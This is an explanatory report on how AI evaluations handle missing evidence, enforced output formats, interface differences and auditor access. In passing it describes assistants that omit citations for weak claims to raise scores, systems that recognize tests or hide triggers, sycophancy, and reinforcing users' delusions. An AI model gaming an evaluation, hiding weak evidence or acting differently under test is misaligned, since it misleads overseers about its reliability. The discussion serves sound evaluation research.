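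If the hospital drops the 80 claims, the support rate is 108 out of 120, or 90%. If it counts them as failures, the rate is 54%, and if it counts them as successes, it is 94%.

### Why evidence goes missing

The citations could be missing for any of four reasons, which differ in what they suggest about the 80 claims.

| Cause | How it could happen here | Are the 80 claims likely to be weaker? |
|---|---|---|
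| The interface has no place for it | The provider's software removes citations from answers in table form | Only if answers in tables are weaker |
| The harness lost it | The hospital's software cuts off long replies | Only if long replies are weaker |
| The system failed to supply it | The assistant found no passage to cite, or forgot to add one | Probably |
| The system or its developer withheld it | The developer hides citations that match the claim poorly | Very likely |

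The statistician Donald Rubin introduced the usual way of classifying such gaps. Evidence is missing completely at random if the gap is unrelated to the claims. If a disk fault erased 80 citations at random, 90% would be a fair estimate for all 200 claims.

Evidence is missing at random if the gaps depend only on things the evaluator can see. Suppose half the claims came from short replies and half from long ones. In the short replies, 80 of 100 claims kept their citations, and the guide supports 76 of those (95%). In the long replies, only 40 of 100 kept them, and the guide supports 32 (80%). If only reply length affected which citations survived, the hospital can apply each rate to all 100 claims in that group. The estimate is then 175 out of 200, or 87.5%, a little below the 90% that comes from excluding claims without citations.

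Missing evidence is hard to score when it is missing not at random, meaning that whether a value is missing depends on the value itself. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) gives two examples: people with very low or very high earnings are the least likely to report them in surveys, and customers with extreme opinions are the most likely to leave online reviews. So the missing cases aren't always the bad ones. An assistant might omit a citation because the claim has no support, or because the fact seems too familiar to need one. If familiarity is the reason, the 80 uncited claims could be better supported than the 120 cited ones.

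The evaluator usually can't distinguish these cases using only the replies. Researchers often drop missing data anyway. According to a survey that Chen and colleagues cite, nearly 40% of papers in top economics journals report missing data, and about 70% of those drop the affected observations.

### What the data support without assumptions

An evaluator who doesn't know why the citations are missing can still draw a conclusion. At worst, the guide supports none of the 80 unchecked claims, and at best it supports all of them. If c is the coverage and s is the support rate among the checked claims, then

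c × s ≤ true rate ≤ c × s + (1 − c).

Here c is 0.6 and s is 0.9, so the true rate is between 54% and 94%. The range is 40 percentage points wide, the same as the missing share. Statisticians call the two ends Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. Chen and colleagues derive the version for ratings from 1 to M, where the width is (M − 1) times the missing share. If 40% of a judge's ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 are missing, the range for the average rating is 1.6 points wide. These bounds are sharp, which means that without further assumptions, every value between them is consistent with the data.

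Testing 20,000 claims with the same coverage would still give a range of 54% to 94%. If the 200 claims are a random sample of what the assistant would say, sampling error widens their range by about 7 points at the bottom and 3 at the top.

The bounds can settle some comparisons. Ignoring sampling error, a rival assistant with full coverage and a support rate of 50% is worse than this one, no matter how many of the 80 claims are supported. If the rival's rate were 80%, it could be better or worse, so the hospital shouldn't rank the two yet.

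Many researchers dislike reporting a range. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, attributes this partly to incentives, because journals and the public reward strong, simple findings. He calls the result "incredible certitude", meaning exact conclusions that rest on assumptions nobody can defend. Reporting only "90%" would be an example, because it silently assumes that the 80 unchecked claims are correct as often as the checked ones. Manski argues that strong assumptions invite disputes and that conclusions drawn from weak ones can win wide agreement. A range of 54% to 94% is arguably too wide to be much use, and the remedy is to collect more evidence.

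The hospital could have a pharmacist search the guide for 20 of the 80 claims, chosen at random. Suppose the guide supports 10 of them. Without assumptions about the other 60, the range narrows to between 59% and 89%. Because the sample is random, the best estimate is that the guide supports 40 of the 80, which makes 148 out of 200, or 74%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 66% to 82%.

Chen and colleagues narrow the range with a language model instead. In their setting, many customers don't rate their support conversations, but the company has the transcripts. The model estimates each customer's satisfaction from the transcript. The estimates don't have to be accurate, because the researchers can measure their errors on customers who did leave a rating. In experiments that combined real conversations with simulated data, this method narrowed the range by about 89%.

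The hospital could do the same with an automatic checker that searches the guide for all 200 claims. Suppose the checker finds support for 97 of the 108 claims that the pharmacist confirmed (90%), and wrongly finds support for 3 of the 12 that the pharmacist rejected (25%). It also finds support for 46 of the 80 uncited claims, which is 57.5%. If q is the share of those 80 that the guide really supports, then

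0.90 × q + 0.25 × (1 − q) = 0.575,

so q is one half, and the total is again 74%. This calculation assumes that the checker makes the same errors on cited and uncited claims. The assumption would fail if the assistant tends to omit citations when the relevant passage is hard to find, because the checker would probably struggle to find those passages too. The 25% error rate also comes from only 12 claims, so I would trust the pharmacist's random sample more.

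### What each rule rewards

Developers choose between versions of a system partly by their scores, so a scoring rule can change how systems behave. Another assistant might also make 200 claims, 150 of them supported. It could cite a passage for every claim or leave the 50 unsupported claims uncited.

| Behavior | Drop gaps | Count gaps as failures | Count gaps as successes | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
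| Cites all 200 claims | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Leaves the 50 weak claims uncited | 100% | 75% | 100% | 75% to 100% |

If the evaluator leaves missing evidence out of the score, the assistant gains 25 points by not citing sources for its weak claims. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a developer who tries several versions and keeps the highest-scoring one will tend to end up with one that cites sources only for its safest claims.

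Counting gaps as failures removes that advantage, but it encourages padding. An uncited claim always scores zero, so adding even an irrelevant citation can only help. If the judge wrongly accepts one bad citation in ten, an assistant that attaches citations to its 50 weak claims can expect five more successes and a score of 77.5%. To prevent this, the scoring rule has to penalize a bad citation more than a missing one, just as a good rule for abstention penalizes a wrong answer more than "I don't know".

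Composite scores can hide the same problem. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *VAHBench*, gave AI agents written briefs for short drama series and scored the finished videos. The score starts with completeness, which is roughly how much of the requested footage the agent delivered. The benchmark multiplies this by an average of four other measures: whether the videos meet the specification, whether faces and cuts are consistent, whether the picture and sound are plausible, and whether the agent worked reliably and reported honestly. If one of these is unavailable, the formula averages the rest:

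S = 100 × C × (z₁ × z₂ × … × z_k)^(1/k),

where C is completeness and z₁ to z_k are the available measures, each with a minimum of 0.05.

In one of the paper's worked examples, completeness, specification and plausibility are all 0.8, the other two measures are missing, and the score is 64. If the consistency check had run and found a complete failure, the score would be 25.4. An agent whose characters change faces from shot to shot would therefore gain almost 39 points if that check didn't run. In general, losing a measure raises the score if it was below the average of the others and lowers it if it was above. Setting both missing measures to their lowest and then their highest possible values gives a range of 16 to 72.

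Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing evidence can raise or lower a score, and they warn against ranking partial results against complete ones. Missing evidence probably had little effect on their own results. Only seven of 240 runs lacked a quality measure, and the agents delivered so little footage in those runs that none scored above 5 out of 100. But all seven came from two agents using the same model, so the gaps weren't random.

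### When is silence bad news?

Counting missing evidence as a failure assumes that the evidence would have been unfavorable. Economists have an argument for this assumption, which *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) traces to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, among others.

Suppose five developers sell drug-dose assistants with support rates of 95%, 85%, 75%, 65% and 55%. Each developer knows its own rate and can prove it for free, and buyers know this.

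1. If every developer stays silent, buyers assume the average, 75%. The developers at 95% and 85% do better by publishing.
2. The average among the silent developers is now 65%, so the one at 75% publishes.
3. The average falls to 60%, so the one at 65% publishes.
4. Only the developer at 55% is still silent, and buyers can work out why.

Economists call this process unraveling. If it runs to the end, buyers are right to assume the worst about anyone who says nothing.

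It can stop early if publishing has drawbacks. Suppose they are equivalent to losing 8 points, perhaps because an audit is expensive or competitors could copy what it reveals. The developers at 95%, 85% and 75% still publish. But the one at 65% would gain only 5 points over the 60% buyers assume, so it stays silent. Buyers then give both silent developers 60%, which is too low for one and too high for the other.

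Unraveling also fails if some developers can't publish and have no way to prove it. Suppose publishing is free again, but five more developers, with the same spread of support rates, use interfaces that can't return citations, and buyers can't tell which developers these are. Buyers would then assume a support rate of about 71% for any silent developer. The two weakest developers who could publish would benefit from staying silent. Buyers would underestimate a developer with a 95% support rate by about 24 points if its interface couldn't return citations.

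Bertomeu and colleagues treat both problems as cases of one model, in which outsiders can't see a developer's cost of disclosure. A developer with value x and cost c publishes if x − c is at least the value buyers assign to a developer that stays silent. Being unable to publish is the same as having an infinite cost.

A disclosure cost does not always stop unraveling, contrary to a common belief. If the weakest of the five developers had a support rate of 5% instead of 55%, the last two silent developers would average 35%. The one at 65% would then give up 8 points to avoid being confused with the other. Real disclosures are also less selective than the simple models predict. Bertomeu and colleagues found that a substantial share of companies' earnings forecasts contained bad news.

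The argument applies better to developers than to models. A developer decides whether to publish a result and can anticipate how buyers will react, whereas an assistant that leaves out one citation may simply have made a mistake.

Even among developers, unraveling seems not to have happened for some kinds of evidence. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compiled about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric in these results, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. The settings most often missing were the limit on reply length and the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outside evaluator had published results. The developers reported none of the basic settings for these pairs, and the outside evaluators reported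 16.6%.

Reporting a sampling temperature takes very little effort, so effort probably isn't why developers leave it out. It seems more likely that readers don't react to the omission, so developers have no reason to publish the value. When almost every developer omits something, readers can also infer very little about any one developer from the omission.

### Reporting the gap beside the score

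Evaluation Cards, the reporting system that Ghosh and colleagues built, leaves an entry empty if a developer hasn't published a result. *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, the EvalEval Coalition paper that describes the system, lists "We do not impute" as its first principle. Another principle is that silence about a safety benchmark is itself information. The two are compatible because the system records omissions separately from results. Missing fields lower a completeness score, which ranges from 0 to 1, but the system has no grades or pass mark. The median completeness across 635 benchmarks was 10.7%.

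Reporting missing evidence as blank avoids inventing results, but it leaves the interpretation to the reader. For the hospital's test, an accurate card would show a 90% support rate on 120 claims, along with 80 blanks. A reader who wants a ranking may sort by the support rate alone, which has the same effect as dropping the blanks.

Another option is to require a minimum amount of evidence before a result counts. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes Evidence Sufficiency Cards, which rate how well the records of an agent's run would let someone reconstruct the decision behind a safety claim. Four inputs that looked alike had sufficiency scores from 0.458 to 0.833 on a 12-field measure, equivalent to 5.5 and 10 complete fields. In a constructed example of a release check, the card for a run with basic logging scored 0.542 and failed, while the card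 for a better-recorded version scored 0.667 and passed. The method can also return "insufficient evidence", which most benchmarks can't. Solozobov presents the demonstration as exploratory, and four inputs are far too few to show where the pass mark should be.

A third design reports a range and uses the lower end as the main score. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) rates how well developers have engineered an AI agent, from 0 to 7 stripes. Language-model judges read a selection of the agent's code and documentation and rate 40 capabilities, such as whether a run has a time limit. Some of these are gates, which an agent must have to rise above a certain level. The researchers tried the system on 30 public agents without running them, which limited every agent to at most two stripes.

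The judges couldn't rate 19% of the combinations of agent and capability. The researchers scored the same ratings under different rules:

| Rule for a gate that the judges couldn't rate | Agents at 0 stripes | At 1 stripe | At 2 stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the lower end of the range | 9 | 20 | 1 |
| Ignore the gate | 1 | 25 | 4 |
| Ignore the gate, with the other scoring rules from an earlier version | 0 | 26 | 4 |

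Changing only the treatment of unrated gates moved 11 of the 30 agents to a different level. None of the nine agents at zero stripes had failed a basic requirement. For all nine, the evidence was compatible with either zero or one stripe, and the headline level was the lower of the two. These agents show why Naik and colleagues insist that nobody should quote a level without its range.

They also traced all 22 missing gate ratings to the evaluators' software, which had left out material that the judges said they needed and that was in the agent's release. Most often this was a code file, and three times it was part of an introductory document that the software had cut off at 6,000 characters. The next version will record whether material was "not shown" to the judges or "not found" in the release, and only material not found will count against an agent.

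This distinction should make the levels more reliable. When a new panel of judges read the same selections, 27 of 30 levels stayed the same. In a separate comparison, where most agents' selections had changed, only 11 of 22 did.

### Testing a rule on hard cases

One possible rule, based on these designs, is to report the score, the coverage and the bounds, and to penalize an omission only if the evaluator asked for the evidence and the system could have supplied it.

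To apply it, the hospital has to find out what happened to its 80 missing citations. Suppose the logs show that the harness lost 30 of them. Another 10 are missing from sentences that need no source, such as advice to ask a pharmacist, so the hospital removes those sentences and has 190 claims left. The assistant left out the remaining 40, even though the hospital had asked for them and the assistant had cited similar claims elsewhere.

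Under the candidate rule, the hospital should count those 40 as failures. But the guide may well support some of them, so the penalty changes what the score measures:

| Question | The 40 omissions count as | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How many of the claims does the guide support? | Unknown | 108 to 178 of 190, or 57% to 94% |
| How often did the assistant give a supporting citation when asked? | Failures | 108 to 138 of 190, or 57% to 73% |

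It is reasonable to measure both whether a system supplies evidence and how many of its claims are supported, but the two need separate scores. The rule should therefore be amended so that the penalty for missing evidence applies to the score for supplying evidence, not to the estimate of how many claims are supported.

The amendment also helps with a system that never cites anything. The original rule would exempt such a system from the penalty if it were unable to cite, so a developer would have a reason to make it look unable. A hospital that needs citations can give the system zero on citation, whatever the reason for the omission. Ability matters if the evaluator wants to call the omission evasive. An assistant that produced 120 citations was clearly able to produce more, although it may not have had a good passage for each claim.

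Timeouts are harder to score because either the harness or the system could cause them. The evaluator can run a second system, known to be reliable, through the same harness on the same items. If the second system times out just as often, the harness is probably the cause. If it times out less often, the evaluator should count the timeouts against the system under test.

A developer may also withhold something the model produced, such as its reasoning text. Withholding it isn't evidence of how the model behaved, so the model's score should stay unknown. An evaluator can still mark the developer down for openness, but should do so with care, since a developer that fears copying may withhold favorable evidence as well as unfavorable.

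An assistant should score higher for writing "I found no source for this" than for leaving the citation out without comment. Neither reply gives the pharmacist a passage to check, but the first includes a warning that the claim needs checking. If the evaluator scores the two replies the same, the scores give the developer no reason to prefer the honest one.

Finally, evaluators need a separate category for checks that don't apply, with rules for using it. If a video in *VAHBench* passes two of three format checks and fails the third, its score is 0.667. If the third result is unknown, the score is 1 and coverage is two-thirds. If the third check doesn't apply, the score is 1 and coverage is complete. Using "doesn't apply" too loosely could therefore hide missing evidence completely. In the hospital's test, someone should decide which sentences need a source before seeing which ones have citations.

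### When the decision can't wait

Suppose the hospital has to decide now whether to release the assistant, and it has only the original range of 54% to 94%. Every value in the range passes if the hospital requires a support rate of at least 50%, and none passes if it requires at least 95%. The missing evidence affects the decision only if the requirement falls inside the range.

Suppose the requirement is 70%, and the benefit or harm of a release grows with the distance from that figure. A release could fall as much as 16 points short of the requirement or exceed it by as much as 24. A hospital that wants to avoid the worst outcome would not release, but one that wants to limit its largest possible regret would, because releasing risks a 16-point harm and waiting risks missing a 24-point benefit. If the requirement is 80%, the figures are 26 and 14, and a hospital using either approach would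 not release.

The right approach depends on how the hospital weighs harm to patients against the loss of a useful tool, so the data can't determine it. Manski makes this point about policy in general, arguing that science can narrow the range of possible consequences but that comparing them requires values. An evaluator who reports only one figure has already made the choice for the hospital, a cautious one if the figure is 54% and a risky one if it is 90%.

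The hospital may also have better options than simply releasing or rejecting the assistant. At five minutes a claim, a pharmacist could check all 80 uncited claims in less than seven hours, which is a small delay for a drug-safety decision. If that is too long, the hospital could release the assistant but show doctors only the claims that carry a citation. If future claims resemble those in the test, the guide will support about 90% of what doctors see, and the hospital will no longer need to know how good the uncited claims were.

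## What does asking for richer output cost, and does it change the system being tested?

The hospital could try to prevent missing citations by requiring a citation and a confidence value in every reply. This helps only if the assistant otherwise behaves as before. By Blackwell's theorem, an ideal grader never does worse with fuller output, but the theorem assumes that the behavior being graded stays the same. In practice, a required format can change the answer, how likely the system is to abstain, and whether it uses its tools.

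### Asking for a format and enforcing it

Asking a model for a confidence value seems to reduce its performance very little, if at all. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared replies on eight tasks with and without this request and found no change in accuracy. The request slightly shifted the internal probabilities of base models.

A fixed format is more demanding. Suppose the hospital wants each reply as JSON, a text format that software can read, with labeled fields for the dose, the confidence and the source. It can ask for this in the prompt and hope that the model complies. Or it can use constrained decoding, in which software sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero at each step and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1. If a reply has to begin with a brace, the model will write a brace, even if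 it gave 95% of its probability to the word "The".

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that using software to enforce an output format raised the share of replies in a valid format from 55.7% to 92.2%. But accuracy fell from 61.5% in free text to 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and to 55.7% when the software also enforced it.

### Does the loss come from the prompt or the decoder?

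Lee and colleagues attribute the drop in performance mainly to the prompt. They tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic and writing, in four formats. For the six open-weight models, asking for a format lowered scores on the reasoning tasks by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6. Three recent closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost almost nothing when asked for a format, and sometimes improved. GPT-5.4 nano did well with JSON, but its mathematics accuracy fell by 59 points under enforced XML, another format with labeled fields, because it filled the answer field with placeholders instead of doing the calculation.

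In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion after testing three open-weight models on 200 school mathematics problems, running each problem with five random seeds.

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced | Loss from enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% | 1.2 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% | 4.4 points |
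| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% | 25.3 points |

The evidence that the decoder causes the accuracy loss comes mainly from Llama. The gpt-oss result is noisy, and both other models were slightly more accurate with enforced JSON than with free text. Verma's advice to measure the loss on the exact model one plans to use is better supported than a general claim about what causes it.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that enforcement shouldn't hurt at all if the prompt asks for the same format that the software enforces. If the right answer fits the format, blocking other text can only make that answer more likely:

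P(right answer, enforced) = P(right answer, not enforced) / Z,

where Z is the probability of the permitted tokens, multiplied over the steps that lead to the right answer, and so is never more than 1. Say the assistant has a 60% chance of writing the right dose in the required format, a 20% chance of writing a wrong dose in that format, and a 20% chance of writing ordinary prose. If the software blocks the prose at the first token, the chance of the right dose rises to 0.6/0.8, or 75%.

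The proof assumes that a right answer in the wrong format is graded as wrong. If the blocked prose had been "The maximum is 4 grams", a lenient grader would have given the assistant 80% without enforcement and 75% with it. The proof also assumes that enforcement leaves the model's reasoning unchanged, but a format enforced from the first token can change it.

In experiments with eleven open-weight models, Nguyen and colleagues found that enforcing an output format matched or beat free generation when the prompt and expected format were the same. The most consistent gains, up to 17.4%, came from restricting the answer as well as the format. For example, when the task was to join the last letters of four words, the software allowed only four-letter answers. Such a restriction is useful in a product, but it gives the model a hint about the answer.

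### What might reconcile these results?

Differences in scoring explain part of the disagreement. Lee and colleagues searched badly formatted replies for an answer, so making replies readable through enforcement added little to the scores in their study. Enforcement raises scores most when the format is itself the task. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) found that enforcement clearly beat free generation when models had to produce JSON to a given specification.

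The difficulty of the problems probably matters too. Verma found that asking Qwen3-8B for JSON raised accuracy by 4.2 points on school problems. Lee and colleagues found that asking the same model for JSON lowered accuracy by 9.1 points on competition problems, and that enforcing the format brought the total loss to 15.6 points.

It also matters whether the format leaves the model room to work out the answer. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave GPT-4o-mini, an older model, 100 hard mathematics problems and collected the answers in four formats. The most restrictive format required the model to submit its answer as a function call, the kind of structured request that agents send to tools.

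| How GPT-4o-mini had to answer | Accuracy | Typical length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, step by step | 60% | 752 |
| Any valid JSON | 51% | 436 |
| JSON with many detailed fields, requested in the prompt | 34% | 852 |
| Forced function call | 10% | 328 |

With the forced call, the model generally sent the answer without working. When the call was optional, the model made it on only 8 of the 100 problems and scored 57%. A test on GPT-4o also suggests that having no room for working lowers scores. GPT-4o scored 17% with a JSON format that had only an answer field, and 59% when Fan added a field for reasoning. The 10% is therefore weak evidence about structured output in general, or about a model that can reason privately before it fills in any fields.

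Length limits can also cause losses that seem to come from the format. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% with Fan's detailed fields, although Lee and colleagues found no loss for the same model with simpler ones. In Fan's test, 49% of the model's JSON replies hit a limit of 2,048 tokens. With a limit of 8,192, it scored 84.0%, so most of the 36-point loss came from replies being cut off. Verma made a similar mistake at first. Qwen3-8B scored only 27.2% in free text because its long reasoning hit the limit before it reached an answer.

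Fan concludes that strong models have enough spare capacity to follow an output format without performing worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores support this, at 88.7% in JSON and 89.3% in free text. But when Fan later repeated one of the detailed-JSON tests on Sonnet, it scored 60% and 63%, down from 93%, while its results in the other formats held steady. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's software. If that is right, a software change can make a system worse in one format only, so an evaluator can't assume that a model that once handled a format well still does.

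### Changes in what the system does

*Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) reports that several open-weight models stopped using their tools when the software enforced a JSON format. Li, Zhang and Lv first noticed the problem in a working product. It is more misleading than a loss of accuracy, which at least shows up in the score. These models begin a tool call with a special tag, and the JSON rules blocked the tokens needed to write that tag, but the models still returned valid JSON.

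If this happened to the drug-dose assistant, the assistant would fill in the source field without opening the guide. An evaluator reading the trace would conclude that the assistant invents its sources, when the evaluator's software had stopped it from opening the guide. Li and colleagues restored tool use by letting the model finish its tool calls before enforcing the format.

Enforcing an output format can also make a system less likely to abstain, even when the format permits abstaining. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) gave Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters a request and ten tools to choose from. For half of the 400 items, no tool was suitable and the right answer was "None". Restricting the output to the ten names and "None" reduced correct abstentions in four of six combinations of model and language, by as much as 29.5 points, and significantly increased them in none.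 The restriction also made the models better at choosing a tool when one was suitable. An evaluator who used this format to measure caution would have underestimated how cautious these models were.

In the experiment, enforcement both limited which words the model could write and ended the reply early. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping after one line lowered the score by 20.0 points and restricting the words raised it by 19.5, so the two effects nearly canceled out. Restricting the words helped mostly by making replies readable. Of the 698 abstentions that the restriction turned from wrong to right across the whole experiment, 545 had previously contained no readable answer.

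Enforcing an output format can also make the contents of valid fields less accurate. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had a model with 1.5 billion parameters turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. All of its entries were valid JSON whether or not the software enforced the format, but 91.5% were correct without enforcement and only 48.0% with it. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. This result comes from one very small model, and another model in the study became more accurate under enforcement. Still, a harness that checked only whether the fields were present would have scored both versions as perfect.

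### Answering first and filling in the fields later

Most of these studies arrive at a similar remedy, which is to let the model answer freely and put the result into fields afterward. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, a second pass significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2, but roughly doubled the number of tokens. Letting the model reason privately before a single formatted reply helped in 43 comparisons but hurt in 11. Fan recovered 80% to 87% of the lost accuracy in two models by asking for free reasoning first and JSON second. Nguyen and colleagues tested a version that lets the model write freely and enforces the format only for the final answer, which added fewer than 15 tokens.

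This remedy is a problem for evaluators because the fields may no longer describe how the system produced its answer. Even the answer can change. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote the reasoning and a much larger one, Qwen3-32B, extracted the answer. From the same reasoning, accuracy was 60.7% when the larger model wrote plain text freely and 68.9% when it had to write JSON with an answer of the right length. An evaluator who saw only the final record would credit the small model with work the larger one had done.

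The risk differs by field. The evaluator can check a copied answer against the original text, and if the first reply's format is regular enough, ordinary software can copy the answer. A citation added in the second pass is more doubtful, because the model may have picked it to fit an answer it had already given. A list of tool calls should come from the harness, not the model.

Confidence is less clear-cut. Kumaran asked models for their confidence in a separate step and examined the internal activity of two of them just after they answered. That activity predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, before anyone asked it to decide. So a confidence value written afterward can reflect something real about the model's state. But the activity predicted the later decision better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, and neither shows how the model arrived at the answer.

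An evaluator could test a second pass by giving it an answer that a different model wrote. If the second pass supplies the same confidence and sources as it does for the system's own answer, those fields probably describe the text and not the process that produced it.

### Is the tested system the one people use?

Evaluators who want token probabilities, enforced formats or detailed logs usually have to use a developer interface (API). Most people use a chatbot, where the provider may add hidden instructions, filters and other software around the model. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compares the two interfaces for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks.

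They sent the same questions to both interfaces within seconds of each other, five times each, between March and May 2026. Every chatbot question went into a new conversation in a fresh browser, with memory and personalization off. They disabled the tools in ChatGPT and Claude, and told Gemini not to search the web because they couldn't turn its search off. They scored both sets of replies with the same software.

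Systems scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the developer interface than as chatbots, and the gap for individual systems ranged from 1.9 to 4.6 points. Their repeated answers to the same question also agreed 2.1 points more often. The largest gap was in a sycophancy test that presents a personal conflict and then a rewritten version in which the moral judgment should be reversed. Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with the user in both versions 28.4 points more often as a chatbot. An evaluator who tested it only through the developer interface would have badly underestimated how readily it agrees with users.

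The systems' ranking also changed between the two interfaces, with an average rank correlation of 0.52. Near-ties account for some of the change. The correlation was 0.11 on a general knowledge test where every system scored between about 92% and 96%, and 0.96 on a harder test where scores ranged from 12% to 63%.

Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the chatbots by adding publicly circulated copies of the chatbots' hidden instructions to the developer requests. The answers became less consistent, much like the chatbots' answers, but the average size of the accuracy gap only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. These figures ignore the direction of each gap, so they are larger than the 3.4-point average. Changing the sampling settings had no significant effect on accuracy. Providers don't reveal which model answers each request, so some of the gap could come from different models under the same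 name. This possibility matters for explaining the gap, but much less for predicting what users will experience.

The gap doesn't always run in the same direction, so an evaluator can't correct for it by subtracting a few points. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another model played a user drawn to conspiracies, delusions or pseudoscience. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior, such as reinforcing delusions, through the developer interface as in ChatGPT. GPT-5 behaved slightly better through the developer interface. The sample was small, and the human graders agreed only moderately. The researchers also found that one developer endpoint reversed its behavior within two months.

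Neither study asked for structured output, so format requirements did not cause the gaps they found. If a test uses a developer interface and also enforces JSON, its results could differ from the chatbot's behavior for both reasons.

Whether the difference matters depends on how people will use the system. If the hospital's staff will receive answers in the same fields as in the test, any accuracy lost to the format belongs in the score. If staff will read ordinary prose, the hospital should run some questions in both prose and JSON. Suppose that of 200 questions, the assistant gets 160 right in both formats, 20 right only in prose, 8 right only in JSON, and 12 wrong in both. Accuracy is 90% in prose and 84% in JSON. If the format made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

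The hospital should also compare how often the assistant abstains and which files it opens, since accuracy alone could miss a change in conduct.

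## Should evaluations require richer output?

If the assistant is right 90% of the time in prose and 84% in JSON, the hospital has to decide whether the extra evidence is worth six points of accuracy. People who write rules for evaluations face the same decision on a larger scale. The argument for requiring richer output has four premises:

1. A claim about a property needs evidence of that property.
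2. Free text often doesn't contain that evidence.
3. The developer or the harness can supply it at an acceptable cost.
4. Whoever makes the claim should supply the evidence.

If all four premises hold, nobody should report that a system is calibrated, grounded or well behaved based on free text alone. Each premise is roughly right, but the exceptions affect which kind of requirement the argument supports.

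### Which claims need more than text?

Anthropic accepts, at least in principle, that safety claims need evidence. Its *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built, and that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it".

A sensible requirement would also accept evidence that doesn't come from the system's output. If the hospital's network blocks the assistant from reaching patient records, the hospital can test the block, without reading any traces, to support the claim that the assistant never opens them. This may be better evidence than a thousand clean runs, because a working block also covers requests that nobody thought to test.

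Free text is enough to measure some properties, such as refusal, but usually not permission violations or intent. Reasoning text can help with both of those. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring a model's reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. This is a reason to require richer output for some claims, but not to require a confidence value from a system that nobody has called calibrated.

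### How much access do auditors need?

Researchers have argued about a closely related question, which is how much of a system its auditors should see. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

- Black-box access lets auditors choose the inputs and see the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities.
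- White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights and the ability to train it further.
- Outside-the-box access covers how the developer built and deployed the system, including training data, source code and the results of internal tests.

Casper and colleagues consider black-box access inadequate for a rigorous audit. No auditor can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so failures with unusual triggers are easy to miss. An auditor with only black-box access also can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. And a developer who knows the test can change the system's answers on it without fixing the underlying flaw. Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should disclose what access they had, and that anyone who wants more scrutiny should arrange more access.

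*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) instead treats black-box access as the necessary minimum. With this access, auditors can attribute what they observe to the system itself and use the same test on systems built in different ways, and the developer doesn't have to reveal code or data. Cen and Alur accept that black-box audits can't show what developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and suggest adding token probabilities or other information where needed. But they think access to the entire training process is often unnecessary.

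The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they address different auditing tasks. An auditor checking whether hiring tools select men and women at similar rates can run the same black-box test on every tool, but an auditor looking for a hidden trigger doesn't know which inputs to try. Finding a trigger is even harder when the system recognizes tests, and Apollo Research (2026) therefore argues that outside evaluators need deeper access, including white-box access.

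Access of this kind differs from rich output. A black box might return one sentence, or an answer with citations and a trace. An auditor with the booking agent's weights could study how it computes its answers, but would need a log to know which files it opened on an employee's computer last Tuesday.

Two proposals from January 2026 try to match access to the purpose of the evaluation. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels and match each to a phrase in the Code:

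| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable | Phrase in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk | "best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capabilities | "the state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the results | "more innovative" |

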